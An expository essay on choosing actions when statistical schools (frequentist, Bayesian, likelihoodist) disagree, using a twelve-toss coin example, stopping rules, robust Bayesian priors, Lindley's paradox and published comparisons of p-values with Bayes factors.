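# Acting well when the correct standard of evidence is itself disputed

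## The rival standards of evidence and a decision on which they disagree

A standard of evidence is a rule for deciding when data are good enough to support a conclusion or an act. Statisticians have developed several such rules and have never agreed on which is correct. The two main schools are the frequentists, who judge a procedure by how often it would err over repeated use, and the Bayesians, who start with a probability for each hypothesis and revise it using the data. A smaller school, the likelihoodists, tries to measure evidence without long-run error rates or prior probabilities. *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) added the pragmatists, who seemed to outnumber the rest. They hold no overall philosophy and pick whatever seems to work for the problem at hand.

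A hospital must decide whether to stop a drug trial even if its statisticians disagree about the correct standard of evidence. Researchers have studied how to choose well in such cases. Some look for acts that remain good choices under different prior assumptions or schools of statistics. Others test statistical models before anyone relies on them, or check stated probabilities against what later happens. The hardest part concerns doubt about the inference framework itself, meaning the whole theory of what data show and when they justify a conclusion or an act. The problem arises because frequentists and Bayesians can give opposite advice from the same data, even from as few as twelve coin tosses.

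### Two meanings of probability

Everyone in this dispute uses the same mathematics of probability. They differ on what the numbers measure.

On one reading, a probability is a fact about the world. A coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if about half of a long series of tosses land heads, or if the coin and the toss have an equal physical tendency to produce heads or tails. On the other reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which can be about an event that will happen only once. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, proposed a way to attach a number to this belief. The person imagines an urn of 100 balls and judges how many would have to be red for drawing a red ball to seem exactly as uncertain as the claim in question. If the answer is 30, the probability is 0.3.

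The difference matters when someone asks how probable it is that a particular coin is fair. For a frequentist the question has no good answer because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains, a hypothesis is simply true or false and has no tendency or frequency of occurring. A Bayesian can answer the question, and the answer is what a person deciding about the coin most wants to know.

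### What each school counts as evidence

A frequentist test evaluates a null hypothesis, which is usually the claim that nothing unusual is going on. The analyst calculates the p-value, the total probability of all results at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Berger and Berry, in *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity* (1988), compare this reasoning to a proof by contradiction in which "impossible" has weakened to "improbable".

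Somebody who always follows the convention is guaranteed to reject true null hypotheses at most 5% of the time. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. Frequentists disagree about what the guarantee is worth. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of the theory, took it to concern only behaviour, in that people who follow the rule will seldom go wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that error rates also bear on what to believe, because a claim earns support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. On both views, the strength of a result depends on the procedure that produced it.

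A p-value is the probability of some aspect of the data given the null hypothesis. Lindley distinguishes this from the probability of the hypothesis given the data, with which it is easily confused. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a student claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and gets five cups out of five right. Someone guessing would get that score once in 32 attempts on average, so p is about 0.03. But if hardly anyone can taste the difference, most people who score five out of five will be lucky guessers.

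A Bayesian assessing the tea taster first states how rare the ability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a prior probability of 1/3 that the student has the ability, defined as being right three times in four. The Bayesian then needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood is (3/4)⁵ for ability and (1/2)⁵ for guessing. Their ratio, about 7.6, is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under ability than under guessing. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2 by 7.6 gives posterior odds of 3.8 to 1 in favour of ability, or a posterior probability of about 0.79.

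Here the two schools roughly agree, but the Bayesian had to choose two numbers to get there, 1/3 and 3/4. A hypothesis that gave no figure, such as "better than guessing", would have needed a further prior over all the figures it allows, and the Bayes factor would have been an average over that prior.

Likelihoodists use the likelihood ratio without a prior. They follow what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood, under which data support whichever hypothesis made them more probable. This avoids any argument over where the prior came from, but it mostly limits likelihoodists to comparing exact hypotheses. Lindley objects that likelihoods, unlike probabilities, do not add. Getting the likelihood of "biased by some amount or other" from the likelihoods of the particular amounts requires a weight for each amount, and those weights are a prior.

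### Three heads in twelve tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets three heads and nine tails. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favours tails. This example is standard in the dispute. Berger and Wolpert (1988) give it with ones and zeroes in place of tails and heads, and refer readers to *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) for more discussion.

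The p-value depends on why the tossing stopped, which the record of the tosses does not show. The tosser may have planned twelve tosses from the start, or may have planned to continue until the third head, which came on the twelfth toss. For a fair coin, all 4,096 possible sequences of twelve tosses are equally probable, and the p-value comes from counting those at least as unfavourable to fairness as the one observed.

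| | Plan: twelve tosses | Plan: stop at the third head |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with two heads or fewer | 79 | 79 |
| Sequences with three heads that count | 220 | 55 |
| p-value | 299/4,096 = 0.073 | 134/4,096 = 0.033 |
| Verdict at the 5% level | do not reject fairness | reject fairness |
| Likelihood, if heads has probability θ | 220 θ³(1−θ)⁹ | 55 θ³(1−θ)⁹ |

The 79 sequences count under both plans. If the tosser is waiting for a third head, they are the cases in which it would take more than twelve tosses. The p-values differ only because of the row below, which covers sequences with exactly three heads. If twelve tosses were planned, the three heads can fall in any of 220 arrangements. If the plan was to stop at the third head, the last toss must be a head, which leaves only 55. A fair coin is therefore less likely to produce a result this extreme under the second plan, and the p-value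 falls from 0.073 to 0.033. (Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338 for the smaller figure, but the count gives 0.0327.) At the 5% level, the same twelve tosses are significant evidence against a fair coin under the second plan but not under the first.

In the last row the plans differ only by a constant, 220 against 55, which cancels in any comparison of two values of θ. Under either plan the data are 4.8 times as probable if the coin lands heads a quarter of the time as they are if it is fair. A likelihoodist therefore reports 4.8 under both plans, and a Bayesian reaches the same posterior under both, provided that the prior does not depend on the plan. Berger and Wolpert point out that the conventional "noninformative" priors recommended by Harold Jeffreys differ between the two plans, so the stopping rule does affect the posterior of an analyst who uses them.

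### Is the stopping rule part of the evidence?

The likelihood principle implies that it is not. The principle says that the evidence in the data depends only on the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data observed, so two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. Bayesians need no further argument for the principle, because the data enter Bayes' theorem only through the likelihood. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum offered a derivation that needs no prior, from premises that many frequentists find plausible. One premise is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the one not run is irrelevant. Mayo has disputed the derivation and others have since defended it, so nobody can treat it as settling the matter.

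The simplest argument for ignoring the stopping rule is practical. Berger and Berry imagine a trial of vitamin C on 17 matched pairs of patients, in which the vitamin does better in 13 pairs and the placebo in 4. If the investigator planned on 17 pairs, p is 0.049. If the plan was to continue until each treatment had done better in at least four pairs, the same results give 0.021. If the investigator died before telling anyone the plan, the p-value cannot be calculated, even though every patient's result is on file.

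Frequentists reply that the stopping rule is more than a private intention. Mayo, in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), argues that it changes what the test can find out, and that this shows in the error rates. Her example is an experimenter who keeps taking measurements until their average lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% boundary. Suppose this happens at the 169th measurement, as it does in *U-Phil Blogging the Likelihood Principle New Summary* (2012). The likelihood is then proportional to the one from a study that fixed 169 measurements in advance and landed on the same boundary. But the experimenter who kept measuring was certain to reach the boundary eventually, even if the true value is exactly zero, so a reader who takes the result at face value is relying on a test that could not have come out any other way.

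Peter Armitage put this to the Bayesians at a meeting recorded by Savage and colleagues in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He described a man who stops sampling once the data have strayed far enough from his hypothesis, and warned: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Leonard Savage answered with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to show that the urn is mostly red draws balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio in favour of red exceeds 10, which takes three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that ratio, even with unlimited draws, is 1 in 27. Savage's general point was that nobody can be sure of sampling their way to strong evidence for a falsehood, and that the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 10 for the wrong one of two exact hypotheses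 is at most a tenth.

This is a good answer for two exact hypotheses, but it is less satisfying when the unknown quantity can take any value. If the true value is very slightly below zero, a determined experimenter will almost surely persuade a Bayesian with a broad prior that it is positive. Savage accepted this, and said that such a Bayesian had been confident from the outset that the value was not close to zero. David Cox objected that the prior had therefore partly prejudged the question. Berger and Wolpert suggest that a Bayesian who suspects the experimenter chose the stopping rule because zero is a real possibility should give zero some prior probability of its own. That Bayesian may then find zero quite plausible even when the average is three standard errors away. So the stopping rule can matter to a Bayesian as a clue to what the experimenter knows.

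George Barnard had taught Savage the principle in the summer of 1952, but by the time of the meeting he accepted only a narrower version. Barnard held that the stopping rule is irrelevant when the analyst is choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when the analyst only wants to know whether the data fit a single hypothesis, with no alternative specified. Savage was not persuaded to narrow the principle. He had thought it "patently wrong" when he first heard it, but now found it "patently right".

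Berger and Wolpert also argue in the frequentist's own terms. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two stopping rules an experimenter follows, and both rules can produce the same data. An analyst whose estimate depends on the rule could instead report the average of the two estimates. If each additional unit of error adds more loss than the one before, the average has a lower expected loss whatever the true value is. This is a strong argument about estimation, but it is weaker for a choice between two acts, where there may be no intermediate option.

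Kubiak argues in *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips' Stopping Rule* that the two sampling plans take different evidence into account, in which case their different p-values are not a problem for frequentists. That may be right, but a likelihoodist will deny that the extra information is evidence about the coin. The argument tends to end in this kind of disagreement. Little notes that both schools cite the same example, repeated looks at the data in a clinical trial, as a counterexample to the other.

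Armitage's worry is serious when people stop collecting data because they like the results so far. Neither plan for the coin does this, including the one that waits for a third head, and the 5% guarantee holds under both. The verdicts still differ because a p-value depends on the list of results that might have occurred, and the plan fixes that list whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

### Keep the coin or replace it

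Suppose the coin's owner has to decide whether to keep using it or replace it. The loss is 4 for replacing a fair coin, 1 for keeping a biased one, and 0 for keeping a fair coin or replacing a biased one.

A Bayesian picks the act with the smaller expected loss. If the posterior probability that the coin is fair is P, replacing it has an expected loss of 4P and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − P, so replacing it is better when P is below 1/5. The stopping rule doesn't affect this choice, but the prior does, and different reasonable priors put P on either side of 1/5.

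The 5% rule ignores the losses. Under it, the owner keeps the coin if twelve tosses were planned and replaces it if the plan was to stop at the third head. A frequentist can choose a different threshold with the losses in mind, but the losses are then averaged over repeated uses of the procedure. Under the twelve-toss plan, the 5% rule means replacing the coin at two heads or fewer, which wrongly discards 1.9% of fair coins, for an average loss of about 0.08 per fair coin. Under the other plan, the figures are 3.3% and 0.13. These figures describe a policy for many coins, but the owner has only one. Lindley answered such appeals to the long run by asking "what long run?", since the analyst could embed the same data in a series with a fixed number of tosses or in one with a fixed number of heads. A likelihoodist reports the likelihood ratio of 4.8 but doesn't recommend an action.

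The owner could want any of four things from a good decision that doesn't settle who is right, and the four are easy to confuse.

The most ambitious aim is to find an act that ranks first under every framework. No such act exists after three heads in twelve tosses, but one would after three heads in forty. Both p-values would then be far below one in a million, and only a Bayesian who began almost certain that the coin was fair would keep it. When such an act exists, the dispute doesn't affect the choice. The choice may still be wrong, because all the calculations assume that the tosses are independent and are invalid if they are not.

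An act that every framework permits is easier to find, because frameworks often permit more than one. A p-value of 0.073 does not prove the coin fair, so the owner may keep it but does not have to. A Bayesian whose probability of fairness is exactly 1/5 may keep the coin or not, and likelihoodism forbids neither. The weakness of this aim is that it can permit too many acts, including some that nobody thinks best.

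Or the owner could look for an act whose worst shortfall is small, where the shortfall is how far the act falls below the best one according to a given framework. Suppose one adviser puts the probability that the coin is fair at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.4. By the first adviser's figures, keeping the coin has an expected loss of 0.9 and replacing it 0.4, so keeping falls short by 0.5. By the second adviser's figures, the losses are 0.6 and 1.6, so replacing falls short by 1.0. Keeping has the smaller worst shortfall, even though the first adviser thinks it a mistake. This comparison works because both advisers are Bayesians and measure loss in the same units. A frequentist has no expected loss for this particular coin, so any method that compares shortfalls across the schools has to supply one.

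Finally, the owner may prefer an act that can be undone. Putting the coin in a drawer and borrowing another is inconvenient but reversible, whereas melting the coin down is final. The value of keeping the choice open depends on whether more tosses are possible, how much effort they would take, and which standard of evidence is used. A Bayesian can take the coin out again, toss it twenty more times and update as usual. A frequentist who does the same has changed the stopping rule after seeing the data, and must either correct the p-value for the second look or have used a measure such as an e-value, which remains valid under repeated looks.

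## Varying the prior to see whether the decision changes

Reasonable people choose different priors for the coin, but the owner only needs to know whether the probability that it is fair is below 1/5. Two people can disagree about that probability and still both put it above 1/5. If every prior worth taking seriously leads to the same act, the owner can act without settling which prior is right.

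Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describes robust Bayesian analysis as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The uncertain input is usually the prior. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, point out that the founders of modern Bayesian statistics did not think anyone's opinions were as exact as a strict Bayesian view assumes. On that view, a person's prior is whatever it is, so there is no sensitivity to study. Bruno de Finetti wanted to know how the answer changes when the initial opinion shifts a little.

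The analyst first chooses a class of priors broad enough to cover what informed people might believe. The analyst then applies Bayes' theorem to every prior in the class, which gives a range of posterior probabilities, and checks which act has the smaller expected loss at each end of that range. For the coin, checking the two ends is enough because the better act changes only once, at 1/5. An act that is better at both ends is robust within the class. If the better act differs between the ends, the analyst has at least learned which differences of opinion matter.

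Whether changing the prior changes the decision depends partly on the losses. In *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing an inference with a decision. A rule such as announcing a discovery whenever the Bayes factor exceeds 10 is only a convention until somebody works out how bad the possible mistakes would be. Even a narrow range of posteriors can change the decision if it straddles the threshold, while a wide range that stays on one side leaves the decision the same.

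### Three priors for the coin

The owner's prior consists of a probability that the coin is fair and a distribution for the chance of heads if it isn't. We set the probability to 1/2, so the prior odds are even, and vary the distribution.

If the alternative is a chance of exactly 1/4, the Bayes factor against fairness is the likelihood ratio of 4.8 from before. If the alternative is less specific, the Bayesian averages θ³(1−θ)⁹, the probability of the observed sequence, over the values of θ that the alternative allows. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the average is 1/2,860, only 1.4 times a fair coin's 1/4,096, because most values of θ make this result very improbable. Restricting the distribution to values from 0 to 1/2 removes many of these values and raises the Bayes factor to 2.7. At even prior odds, the probability of fairness is 1/(1 + Bayes factor).

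| Chance of heads if the coin is biased | Bayes factor against fairness | Probability of fairness | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1/4 | 4.8 | 0.17 | replace |
| uniform from 0 to 1/2 | 2.7 | 0.27 | keep |
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.4 | 0.41 | keep |

Only the first prior justifies replacing the coin, and it is suspicious because its alternative, 1/4, exactly matches the three heads in twelve tosses. Someone who named 1/4 before the tosses can claim the full 4.8, but choosing it afterwards uses the data twice.

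No alternative can have a Bayes factor above 4.8. The Bayes factor for a spread-out alternative is an average of the Bayes factors for the exact values of θ within it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which belongs to the value that fits the data best, here 1/4. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage gave this result in 1963, and *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) built on it to derive several tighter bounds. Given this limit, an owner who starts out more than 55% sure that the coin is fair should keep it, whatever that owner thinks biased coins are like.

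### Contaminating a prior

A critic can always propose a fourth prior to add to these three. A more systematic approach is to start with one prior π₀ as a best attempt and allow that it may be partly wrong. The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where ε is the share of the prior in doubt and q is any distribution from a permitted set. With ε = 0.2, the analyst gives π₀ 80% of the weight and gives the other 20% to any distribution in the permitted set.

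If π₀ is the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for a biased coin and q can be any distribution, the uniform part contributes 0.8 × 1.43 to the Bayes factor against fairness, and the contaminating part contributes 0.2 times something between 0 and 4.8. The contaminating part contributes nothing if q consists entirely of coins that never land heads, which the three heads have ruled out, and most if q puts everything on 1/4. The Bayes factor therefore lies between 1.15 and 2.11, and the probability of fairness between 0.32 and 0.47. Both ends of that range are well above 1/5, so keeping the coin is robust within this class. It stays robust until ε reaches about 0.76, when the original prior has only about a quarter of the weight.

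Every prior in this class assigns a probability of exactly 1/2 to the coin being fair, but after the tosses the posteriors range from 0.32 to 0.47. This widening is called dilation, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) describes as a form of non-robustness in Bayesian inference. It doesn't change the decision here because the whole range stays on one side of the decision threshold.

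The width of the range depends partly on how surprising the data are. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, considered one measurement of an unknown quantity, with a standard error of 1 and a normal prior centred on 0 with variance 2. Sivaganesan set ε at 0.1 and required the contaminated prior to keep a single peak at 0. When the measurement is 1, the interval with a 95% posterior probability under the original prior has a probability between 0.945 and 0.951 across the class of contaminated priors. When the measurement is 3, far from where the prior expected it, the range is 0.861 to 0.963. A person whose prior fits the data badly therefore has more reason to worry about small errors in that prior.

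### How low can the probability of the null hypothesis go?

The same idea helps interpret published p-values, which come without any prior. A reader can start with even odds on the null hypothesis, then search a class of priors over the alternatives for the one that makes the null hypothesis least probable given the data. Anyone who starts with even odds and whose prior belongs to that class must give the null hypothesis at least that posterior probability.

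Berger and Sellke did this for the mean of normally distributed data with a known spread. The table gives their bounds for two-sided p-values, which count departures in both directions, and the corresponding figures for the coin.

| Permitted alternatives | Coin | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any distribution | 0.17 | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| any distribution symmetric about the null value | 0.29 | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
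| symmetric with a single peak there | 0.36 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| normal, centred on the null value | – | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.0235 |

At p = 0.05, even the prior least favourable to the null hypothesis leaves it with a probability of 0.128, more than twice the p-value. Under the symmetric classes, the probability is at least 0.227. An owner with the same losses as in the coin example, even prior odds and no suspicion about the direction of any bias would therefore not replace anything at p = 0.05. The same holds for the tosses themselves, since every symmetric alternative in the coin column leaves the probability that the coin is fair above 1/5. An owner who already suspected a bias towards tails cannot assume symmetry and has to use the first row.

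*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) proposes a lower bound on the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis that needs only the p-value. For p below 1/e, about 0.37, the bound is −e p ln p. One derivation compares the distribution of p under the two hypotheses. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the alternative, suppose its density is ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1, so that small values are more common. The ratio of the first density to the second is smallest when ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals −e p ln p. At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29 for the null hypothesis at even prior odds, almost exactly the figure for symmetric single-peaked priors.

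The formula is supposed to approximate a Bayesian calculation, but for the coin its result again depends on the stopping rule. The p-value of 0.073 for a plan of twelve tosses gives a bound of 0.52, while the p-value of 0.033 for stopping at the third head gives 0.30. The 0.52 is also not a real bound here, since the uniform prior from 0 to 1/2 gives a lower Bayes factor of 0.37 in favour of fairness. This happens because that prior is lopsided and the formula suits symmetric ones.

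Sellke and colleagues use a simulation that counts errors to address frequentists, who may have no interest in a posterior probability. In a long series of simulated drug trials, half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials that end with p very close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs will have a negligible effect, and typically the figure is nearer 50%. If a drug does nothing, p falls between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. If it works, p falls there in at most 3.7% of trials, however strong the drug is, because a strong drug usually produces a much smaller p. So a result in that interval can never favour the drug by more than 3.7 to 1. The 5% guarantee still holds, but it applies to all results below 0.05 taken together, and 0.049 is among the weakest of them.

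The more serious objection is to placing a lump of prior probability on a single value. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016) quotes George Casella and Roger Berger's charge that concentrating probability on the null value biases the prior in its favour "as much as possible". In the coin example, a uniform prior from 0 to 1, with no special probability for fairness, gives a posterior probability of 0.046 that the coin favours heads or is exactly fair, which is between the two p-values. The large conflict appears only when the prior gives "exactly fair" a probability of its own.

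Whether to give the null value special belief depends on the subject. Fair coins exist, and a drug may well do almost nothing. Berger and Sellke add that a narrow interval around the null value gives essentially the same bounds as the exact value, and Sellke and colleagues limit the interval's half-width to a quarter of a standard error. Where no particular value deserves special belief, the objection succeeds and the bounds don't apply.

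### Lindley's paradox

With a large sample, the conflict can become a reversal. Suppose an analyst takes n measurements from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ and tests whether its mean μ is zero. If μ is zero, the sample mean is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ/√n. Under the alternative, μ has a normal prior centered on zero, also with standard deviation σ, so the sample mean has variance σ² + σ²/n.

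Write z for the number of standard errors between the sample mean and zero. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis:

B = √(1 + n) · exp(−z² / [2(1 + 1/n)])

Now let n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, so that p = 0.05. The exponential is about 0.147 and the square root about 100, so B is about 14.7. At even prior odds, the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.94, although a frequentist would reject it at the 5% level on the same data. For the same prior, z and p, Berger and Sellke give posterior probabilities of 0.37 at 10 observations, 0.60 at 100 and 0.82 at 1,000. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) explains that, with p fixed, the Bayes factor grows without limit as n increases, for almost any choice of prior on μ.

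The sample mean is 0.0196σ, and the usual 95% interval puts μ between zero and about 0.04σ. The alternative assigns that interval a prior probability of only 1.6%, because it spreads probability over effects fifty times larger. An effect of zero fits the data imperfectly, but the alternative as a whole predicts them much worse.

Harold Jeffreys worked out the mathematics in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. Maurice Bartlett soon noticed that Lindley had left out the width of the prior. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) derives an approximation in which the Bayes factor is proportional to that width. Making the prior ten times as wide raises the Bayes factor from 14.7 to about 146, although the observations haven't changed. This is awkward for Bayesians who choose a very wide prior to seem neutral, because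 in a test of this kind a wide prior favours the null hypothesis, and does so without limit as the width increases.

There is no agreed resolution. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, blames the use of an exact null value as a stand-in for a small range of acceptable ones. This explanation is convincing for many applied problems. At 10,000 observations, a quarter of a standard error is 0.0025σ, and few people who test whether a treatment "has no effect" mean anything so precise. If they mean that the effect is too small to matter, they can see that it is from the interval, which runs from zero to 0.04σ. This explanation is less convincing in particle physics, where, Cousins notes, researchers often believe a null hypothesis to a precision far beyond what they can measure. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead uses priors that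 express complete indifference to the sample size, so the Bayes factor no longer depends on n. But this only helps analysts who are indifferent, which excludes a physicist with a theory about the size of the effect.

### When more data settle the matter

Bayesians often say that the choice of prior stops mattering once there are enough data, and this is usually right for estimating a quantity. Suppose one person starts with a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, and another starts with a prior concentrated around 1/2, with about the weight of twenty earlier tosses. After three heads in twelve tosses, their estimates are 0.29 and 0.41. After 300 heads in 1,200, they are 0.250 and 0.254.

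The decision about the coin can converge even faster. If twelve more tosses brought three more heads, making six in twenty-four, the three priors in the first table would put the probability of fairness at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.17, and all three would favour replacing the coin. But this agreement would be fragile. If the widest prior were contaminated by 20%, with all of the contamination on coins that never land heads, its figure would rise from 0.17 to just over 0.2, and the owner would keep the coin.

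The prior's effect on an estimate fades as data accumulate, but its effect on a Bayes factor can persist. If a coin really favours tails, the Bayes factor from the uniform prior on 0 to 1/2 approaches twice the one from the uniform prior on 0 to 1, and further tossing doesn't remove the difference. Schad and colleagues stress that such dependence persists even when the data are highly informative. The dependence usually stops mattering for the decision, since a factor of two makes no difference when both Bayes factors are in the millions. Lindley's paradox seems to be an exception, but it holds p at 0.05 while the sample grows, whereas a coin with a definite bias gives p-values that shrink rapidly towards zero. If a long series still gives p = 0.05, the true probability is very close to the null value, and the width of the prior continues to decide the result.

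No amount of data can correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability. For example, a coin lands heads 40% of the time, but its owner allows for only two possibilities, that it is fair or that it lands heads a quarter of the time. The results will look more like those of a fair coin, so each additional thousand tosses will make the owner surer that the coin is fair. A second owner who allows for every value from 0 to 1 will become equally sure that it isn't.

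### Running Bayes' theorem backwards

When people cannot agree on a prior, they can start from a conclusion and ask which prior would lead to it. I. J. Good suggested this in 1950, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work on the idea. Good's example was extrasensory perception, on which believers and sceptics will never share a prior. Guessing n random digits in a row correctly is 10ⁿ times as probable if the guesser has a power that never fails as it is by luck. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on the power were below 1 to 1,000 should still think it less likely than not. After twenty, anyone who still disbelieves must have started with odds below 1 to 10²⁰, and has to defend that number.

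Replacing the coin is right when the prior probability that it is fair is below 0.55 if the alternative is exactly 1/4, below 0.41 if the alternative is uniform from 0 to 1/2, and below 0.26 if it is uniform from 0 to 1. An owner who got the coin as change in a shop has a prior above all three thresholds, but one who bought it from a magician might not.

Berger and Sellke used the same calculation to find what prior would justify reading a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% probability that the null hypothesis is true. The reader would have to give the null hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.15 and spread the remaining 0.85 over the alternatives in the symmetric way most damaging to the null. Berger and Sellke doubt that anyone would tolerate such a prior if a Bayesian stated it openly.

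Held and colleagues apply a version for estimated effects to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. The trial found that the odds of death were about 41% lower with the drugs. They took a sceptic's prior, centred on no effect, and narrowed it until the 95% posterior interval just reached zero effect. A sceptic with that prior would have thought a reduction of more than 16% unlikely before seeing the trial. To be that sceptical on the basis of evidence, a person would need something like an earlier trial that found no effect, with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group. Doctors without such evidence could not easily justify dismissing the result.

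Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people pick whatever prior yields the answer they want. It would, if they didn't then compare that prior with outside knowledge. The method is only as good as this comparison, and when a finding has no precedent, there may be little outside knowledge to use.

### The class of priors is also a choice

Somebody still has to choose the class of priors, and the answer can depend on that choice. If the class admits every possible alternative, the probability that the coin is fair runs from 0.17 to 1, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. The upper end comes from alternatives that nobody holds, such as coins that never land heads. A class containing only the uniform prior gives a single figure of 0.41, which doesn't show whether the answer would change under a different prior. Watson and Holmes describe the difficulty of capturing plausible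 doubt about the prior while keeping the class easy to specify and the calculation manageable. Sivaganesan and Berger studied contaminations with a single peak, which excludes many bizarre priors, but that restriction is a further judgement about what is plausible.

Two owners who agree on ε can also both carry out a robust analysis correctly and get different results, because they centre it on different priors. With ε = 0.2 around the uniform prior, keeping the coin was robust. With the same ε around the belief that biased coins land heads exactly a quarter of the time, the probability of fairness runs from 0.17 to 0.21, and the better act changes within the class, so the second owner gets no recommendation.

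One response is to publish the point at which the decision flips instead of defending a particular class of priors. Berger and Sellke favour a similar approach, in which the report gives the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors and readers find their own. An owner can check "Keep the coin unless you were less than 26% sure that it was fair" against what they know, whereas to use "robust for ε = 0.2" they must accept a number that someone else picked. Publishing the flipping point helps most when it is far from what anyone believes. It doesn't help the owner whose range is 0.17 to 0.21, who must either toss the coin again or adopt a further rule for acting on a set of priors.

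## How often the choice of standard changes a conclusion in practice

Writers on the foundations of statistics use the twelve tosses because the two schools disagree about them, so the example cannot show how common such disagreement is. Harold Jeffreys thought it was rare. In 1934 Ronald Fisher, who had done much to popularise the p-value, suggested to him that they try their methods on the same puzzles. Three years and several letters later, Jeffreys concluded that it would "only be once in a blue moon that we would disagree" (quoted in van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues, 2019, *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*).

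Whether Jeffreys was right depends on what counts as disagreeing. Two analysts can report different numbers but describe the result in the same words, or describe it differently without anyone acting differently. Disagreement over the numbers is common, but it changes what people do much less often.

### 855 published t-tests

In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (2011), Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues collected 855 t-tests (standard tests for a difference between averages) from 252 articles in the 2007 issues of two psychology journals, leaving out tests that came from multiple comparisons. For each test, they calculated the p-value and a Bayes factor comparing "no effect" with a default prior over effect sizes.

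P-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed on which hypothesis the data favoured, but they often disagreed on how strongly. Journals usually accept a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 as a finding, yet in 70% of these cases the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis was no more than 3. On Jeffreys's scale, evidence this weak is worth no more than a bare mention, and Wetzels and colleagues call it "anecdotal". If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 3 leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of 1/4.

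In one of their examples, an experimenter induced half of 20 participants to move in a way stereotypical of overweight people. Those participants then rated a vaguely described stranger higher on traits from the same stereotype than the others did. The difference was 0.93 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, and the two-sided p-value was about 0.05, but the Bayes factor was only 1.56.

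The 70% figure depends partly on the default prior, which gives even odds that the true effect is larger than one standard deviation in either direction. A prior this wide favours the null hypothesis, as in Lindley's paradox. A narrower prior would lift some of the Bayes factors above 3, but mostly for results with p near 0.01. Under Berger and Sellke's bounds, a symmetric prior with a single peak at zero cannot give a Bayes factor above about 2.4 when p is 0.05, but can give one of about 8 when p is 0.01. Results just below 0.05 are therefore weak evidence under any prior of this shape, not only the default.

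An editor who requires p below 0.05 would publish all results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, while one who requires a Bayes factor above 3 would reject most of them. Wetzels and colleagues mention Daryl Bem's nine experiments on precognition, which had more than 1,000 participants in total. Eight gave a significant result, but most of the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, and a Bayes factor analysis of all nine found about as much evidence against precognition as for it.

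### Four teams and two datasets

Wetzels and colleagues applied each standard mechanically, which is not how a careful statistician works. Van Dongen and colleagues instead gave two small datasets to two frequentist and two Bayesian teams, and asked each team for an analysis and an interpretation in about 300 words.

The first dataset concerned cetirizine, an allergy drug that some women take during pregnancy. Birth defects occurred in 14 of 181 pregnancies with the drug (7.7%) and 97 of 1,685 without it (5.8%). The two frequentist teams got different p-values, 0.37 and 0.29, because they used different tests. One Bayesian team found the data 1.8 times as probable if the drug raises the rate of birth defects as they are if it makes no difference. Andrew Gelman, working alone as the other Bayesian team, estimated the difference at two percentage points with a standard error of two. He added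 that the data would hardly change the view of anyone who already expected a difference of less than one point. All four teams considered the data inconclusive.

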